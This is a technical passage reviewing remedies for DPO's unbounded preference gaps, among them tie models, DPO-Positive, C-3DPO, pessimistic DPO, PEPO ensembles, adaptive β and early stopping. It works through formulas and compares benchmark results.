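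Three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters were trained on UltraFeedback, and their answers were compared with GPT-4's on two chat benchmarks. RDPO, which has no finite optimum, did best overall, coming first in three of the six tests. ML-RDPO came first in two and RPO in one. RIPO, which has a finite optimum, did less well than RDPO. Adding a penalty to RDPO to keep its margins within a fixed range improved the results for two of the models.

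When Viano and colleagues swapped the two scores in up to 30% of pairs, RDPO deteriorated quickly with high trust in the scores but hardly at all with lower trust. ML-RDPO can also use pairs without scores, and it beat DPO when only half the pairs had scores.

Ties are a cruder kind of grade. Developers usually throw them away, and Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, quote the Llama 3 report as an example: its DPO data excluded pairs with similar responses. Such filtering leaves the most one-sided preferences in the dataset. Chen, Yang and colleagues instead replace the Bradley–Terry model with one of two older models that include ties. In the version named after Davidson, with its setting chosen so that equal responses tie half the time,

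p(win) = 1/(1+s)², p(tie) = 2s/(1+s)², p(loss) = s²/(1+s)², where s = e^(−βh/2)

Suppose judges prefer y_w in nine of ten comparisons and call the tenth a tie. Discarding the tie makes the remaining judgments unanimous, so the optimal gap is infinite. Keeping the tie gives a finite optimum at βh = 2 ln 19, or about 5.9. There is still no finite optimum when every judge prefers y_w.

Their experiments covered translation and summarisation. For translation, a model wrote 32 versions of each sentence and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better version as the winner, kept the policy closer to the reference but gave worse translations at nearly every level of divergence. The two models with explicit ties also kept the policy closer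 to the reference, but without the loss in quality.

### Anchoring the responses in a pair

Another group of remedies targets the fall in the preferred response's probability. Write a for the log-ratio of the preferred response and b for that of the rejected one, so that h = a − b. DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts a penalty inside the sigmoid whenever a is negative:

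−ln σ(β × [a − b − λ max(0, −a)])

If the preferred response's log-ratio a has fallen to −10 and the rejected response's log-ratio b to −14, the gap is 4 and DPO's loss is only 0.51 at β = 0.1. With λ = 5, DPO-Positive's bracket is −46 and its loss is 4.6, so training raises the preferred response's probability again. But if a stays at zero, b can still fall without limit, and the loss falls with it. Holding the preferred response at its original probability also does little to constrain the rest of the policy. A long response may have started at a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, and keeping it there leaves almost all the probability free to move among other responses.

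A stronger change is to add a supervised loss, −α ln π(y_w), which rewards every increase in the preferred response's probability. That probability has to come from other responses, including ones that nobody compared. On a deterministic pair, however, the added loss pushes in the same direction as DPO. If only two responses are possible, both terms favour giving the preferred one all the probability. Adding the loss to prevent displacement therefore makes the policy more deterministic, and often less varied.

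C-3DPO, the method of Asadi and colleagues, constrains the probabilities of the two responses jointly. One version adds λ(a + b)² to the DPO loss, which penalises the pair when both log-ratios are large and have the same sign. The paper presents this penalty as a way to prevent displacement, but it also keeps the gap between a and b finite. The preferred response's probability can't exceed 1, so its log-ratio, a, has a maximum. Once a reaches that maximum, any further fall in b increases the penalty. For two equally likely responses, with β = 0.1 and the paper's λ of 0.0002, the optimal gap is about 23. The other version keeps the sum of the two probabilities constant. This stops the pair from losing probability to uncompared responses, but the dispreferred response's probability can still fall to zero.

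Asadi and colleagues used both versions to train a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback. Claude compared the resulting models' answers with DPO's on 200 prompts, over ten random seeds, and the first version did better. It also scored above DPO-Positive on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark. They add that the best models usually made some unseen answers more probable, so a constraint that prevented this altogether would probably reduce quality.

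### Penalising distance from the reference

Fisch and colleagues propose pessimistic DPO, which restores an explicit divergence:

DPO loss + γ × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF. It averages over the reference policy's responses, and it goes to infinity if the policy stops writing any of them. A loser can therefore never reach zero. For two equally likely responses, one of which always wins, setting the derivative to zero gives these optima at γ = 0.01:

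| β | Best gap h | Probability of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | above 0.9999 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

For longer responses, Fisch and colleagues estimate the divergence from the two responses in each pair, as if both were samples from the reference policy. With the winner's probability held fixed, the optimum is then

h = (1/β) × ln(β/γ − 1)

This is the target of conservative DPO with ε = γ/β. It is also Kruzhilov's formula for where an ordinary DPO run stops, with γ in place of the gradient tolerance τ. However, the estimate makes the method look better than it is, because the exact divergence weights each response by its reference probability. A rejected response that started at a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ therefore gets almost no protection of its own.

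The reversed divergence also does little to prevent strange new responses. Suppose a policy gives 90% of its probability to a string that has probability 10⁻⁴⁰ under the reference policy, and scales every other response down to a tenth of its reference probability. The divergence used in RLHF would be about 83, but the reversed one is 2.3, because it reflects only the tenfold drop in the probability of the usual responses.

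Fisch and colleagues tested pessimistic DPO on three strictly ordered responses with deterministic labels. Its solutions stayed finite and hardly changed when they added the comparison between the first and last responses, whereas IPO's solutions did change. With language models, however, pessimistic DPO did no better than distilling a reward model, even though they raised γ gradually from 0.0001 to 0.01 during training.

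### An ensemble that has to agree

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, deal with uncompared responses by training several policies. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference pairs into L separate parts and trains one policy on each, with a slightly weakened DPO loss. To generate text, PEPO first corrects the policies' probabilities to put them on a common scale. It then gives each response the lowest of its corrected probabilities and rescales the results to sum to 1.

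Ignoring the correction, suppose one member gives three responses probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The minimums are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. If training on one part of the data raises one member's probability for an odd response, the other members' probabilities for it probably won't rise too, so taking the minimum removes the increase.

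Taking the minimum does not help with a losing response that all the members have learned to avoid. The weakened loss is −ln σ(βh + λ), where λ is in practice an adjustable setting. On a pair with unanimous preferences, this loss still keeps falling as h grows. The theory avoids this by assuming bounded rewards and allowing only policies with bounded implicit reward differences, which excludes deterministic preferences.

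Within those limits, PEPO's guarantee improves on DPO's. To do nearly as well as a given good policy, PEPO needs data that cover only that policy's responses, while DPO's guarantee needs data that cover every policy's. PEPO also doesn't require the developer to know which model wrote the responses. But the proof applies only to a finite table of prompts and responses, and it requires data that grow with the square of the number of possible responses, which is far too much data for text. The theorem can also call for more ensemble members than are useful. For one prompt with 20 responses and a 5% chance of failure, its formula gives L = 32, but three members worked best in an experiment of that size.

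The language-model results are good. Barla and colleagues trained models on UltraFeedback and measured how often each model, at its method's best epoch, gave better answers than its starting model on AlpacaEval 2. χ²PO is a DPO variant with a stronger divergence penalty.

| Starting model | PEPO | χ²PO | DPO with a supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

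Ordinary DPO improved for the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. PEPO levelled off instead, using an ensemble of three members for Llama and two for the 7-billion-parameter models. A larger ensemble did worse on the smaller models because each member had less data.

PEPO needs little extra memory, because the members share one frozen model and differ only in small adapters, each adding about 0.5% to 1.5% to the parameter count. Generation is slower. Exact sampling draws a response from one member and often rejects it, especially when the members disagree, so the large experiments approximated it by applying the minimum token by token. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights, so it can't be used before a later stage of reinforcement learning.

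### Adjusting β for each pair

Several methods vary β during training, which can change how fast the gap grows but can't make the optimum finite on a unanimous pair. They differ in which pairs they slow down. β-DPO raises β for batches with large average gaps. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents ε-DPO, which tends to do the reverse. It estimates the policy at a slightly higher and a slightly lower β by mixing the current policy's outputs with the reference policy's. If the lower β would separate the two responses better, ε-DPO uses it for that pair. Confidently ranked pairs therefore tend to get a weaker penalty, and confusing ones a stronger one.

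Their results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model include TR-DPO, which updates the reference policy during training:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| IPO | 35.6 | 30.5 |
| β-DPO | 43.4 | – |
| TR-DPO | 43.5 | 34.7 |
| ε-DPO | 46.4 | 36.7 |

Lee and colleagues took the other methods' figures from earlier papers, so differences in tuning may explain part of ε-DPO's lead. Still, ε-DPO did well while relaxing the penalty on pairs the policy already ranked with confidence, which is some evidence against the view that one-sided pairs are the main problem.

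*Margin Adaptive DPO* multiplies each pair's loss by a weight based on a reward model's margin. The weights are meant to move the optimum to c times the true reward difference, with c below 1 for easy pairs. They can do this only through labels that favour the response that usually loses, so they don't change the optimum of a unanimous pair. A safeguard against exploding gradients weakens the effect further by resetting the weight of those labels to 1 for easy pairs. With a true difference of 8 and c = 0.5, the optimum is 7.98 instead of the intended 4.

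An ablation in the same paper is more informative than its theory. On Reddit summaries, ordinary DPO's wins over the untrained model exceeded its losses by 42 to 45 percentage points, depending on the sampling temperature. Giving less weight to pairs with an obvious winner raised this margin to between 48 and 52 points. Giving more weight to close pairs instead raised it to between 80 and 83, so most of the gain came from learning more from close pairs.

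### Stopping earlier and collecting better data

Early stopping needs no new loss, but it needs a good signal for when to stop. Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss was not the best one, and that higher losses often went with better answers. A developer can instead save checkpoints, generate answers from each and have a judge compare them, so Barla and colleagues go too far in ruling out early stopping on the grounds that nobody can watch the win rate during training. A stronger objection is the compromise Fisch and colleagues described, in which one stopping time has to serve every pair.

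*New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) describes a theoretical drawback of early stopping and weight decay. Both restrict which policies training can reach, and under such a restriction DPO and RLHF no longer have exactly the same optimum. A developer may not mind this, but can't then cite DPO's derivation from RLHF as the reason to trust the result.

The justification for raising β has a similar gap. Hu and colleagues prove that varying β moves DPO's optimum between the reference policy and one that always gives the single best response, provided every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. They note that a dataset with one label per prompt can break this condition. They also prove that no single setting suits all prompts for a broad family of losses that includes DPO and IPO. If training improves the policy where the reference was poor,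 it must worsen the policy somewhere the reference was already ideal.

More labels per pair supply the missing upsets directly, but only where judges disagree, and they multiply the cost of labelling.

Fresh samples also help by slowing training as wrong answers become rare. Suppose a program checks answers and the policy is wrong 1% of the time. Only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs then contain one right and one wrong answer, so few pairs push the gap wider. The optimal gap is still infinite. If probability shifts to a new bad response, that response soon appears among the samples and is marked as the loser.

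### How the remedies compare

| Change | Finite gap if one answer always wins? | Restrains uncompared responses? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative DPO | Yes | No | Understates real certainty |
| Robust DPO | No, and pushes harder | No | Needs a known error rate |
| Scores (RPO, RIPO, ML-RDPO) | Yes | No | Reliable scores |
| Ties | Only if some judges call a tie | No | Tie labels |
| DPO-Positive | No | Barely | An extra setting |
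| Supervised term | No | Partly | Less variety |
| C-3DPO, first version | Yes | Partly | An extra setting |
| Pessimistic DPO | Yes | Weakly | Estimating the divergence |
| PEPO | Not in practice | Yes | Slower generation, no single model |
| Adaptive β | No | No | More tuning or a reward model |
| Early stopping | No, but halts the growth | Limits all drift | Undertrains some pairs |
| Larger β | No, only slower growth | Only by slowing training | Slower learning on every pair |
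| Repeated labels | Only if judges disagree | No | Several times the labelling |
| Fresh samples | Only with soft labels | Yes | Generation and scoring |

Only pessimistic DPO has been tested in a setting designed around deterministic preferences, and that setting had three possible responses and no language model. The UltraFeedback experiments on PEPO, C-3DPO, ε-DPO and the score-based methods all used pairs with a single winner, so every label looked certain. None of these experiments also trained on the same pairs with mixed labels, so the gains could come from better handling of one-sided preferences or from something else. The earlier study of soft labels came closer to this comparison. In that study, the version with a finite optimum matched the preferences better but produced worse responses.
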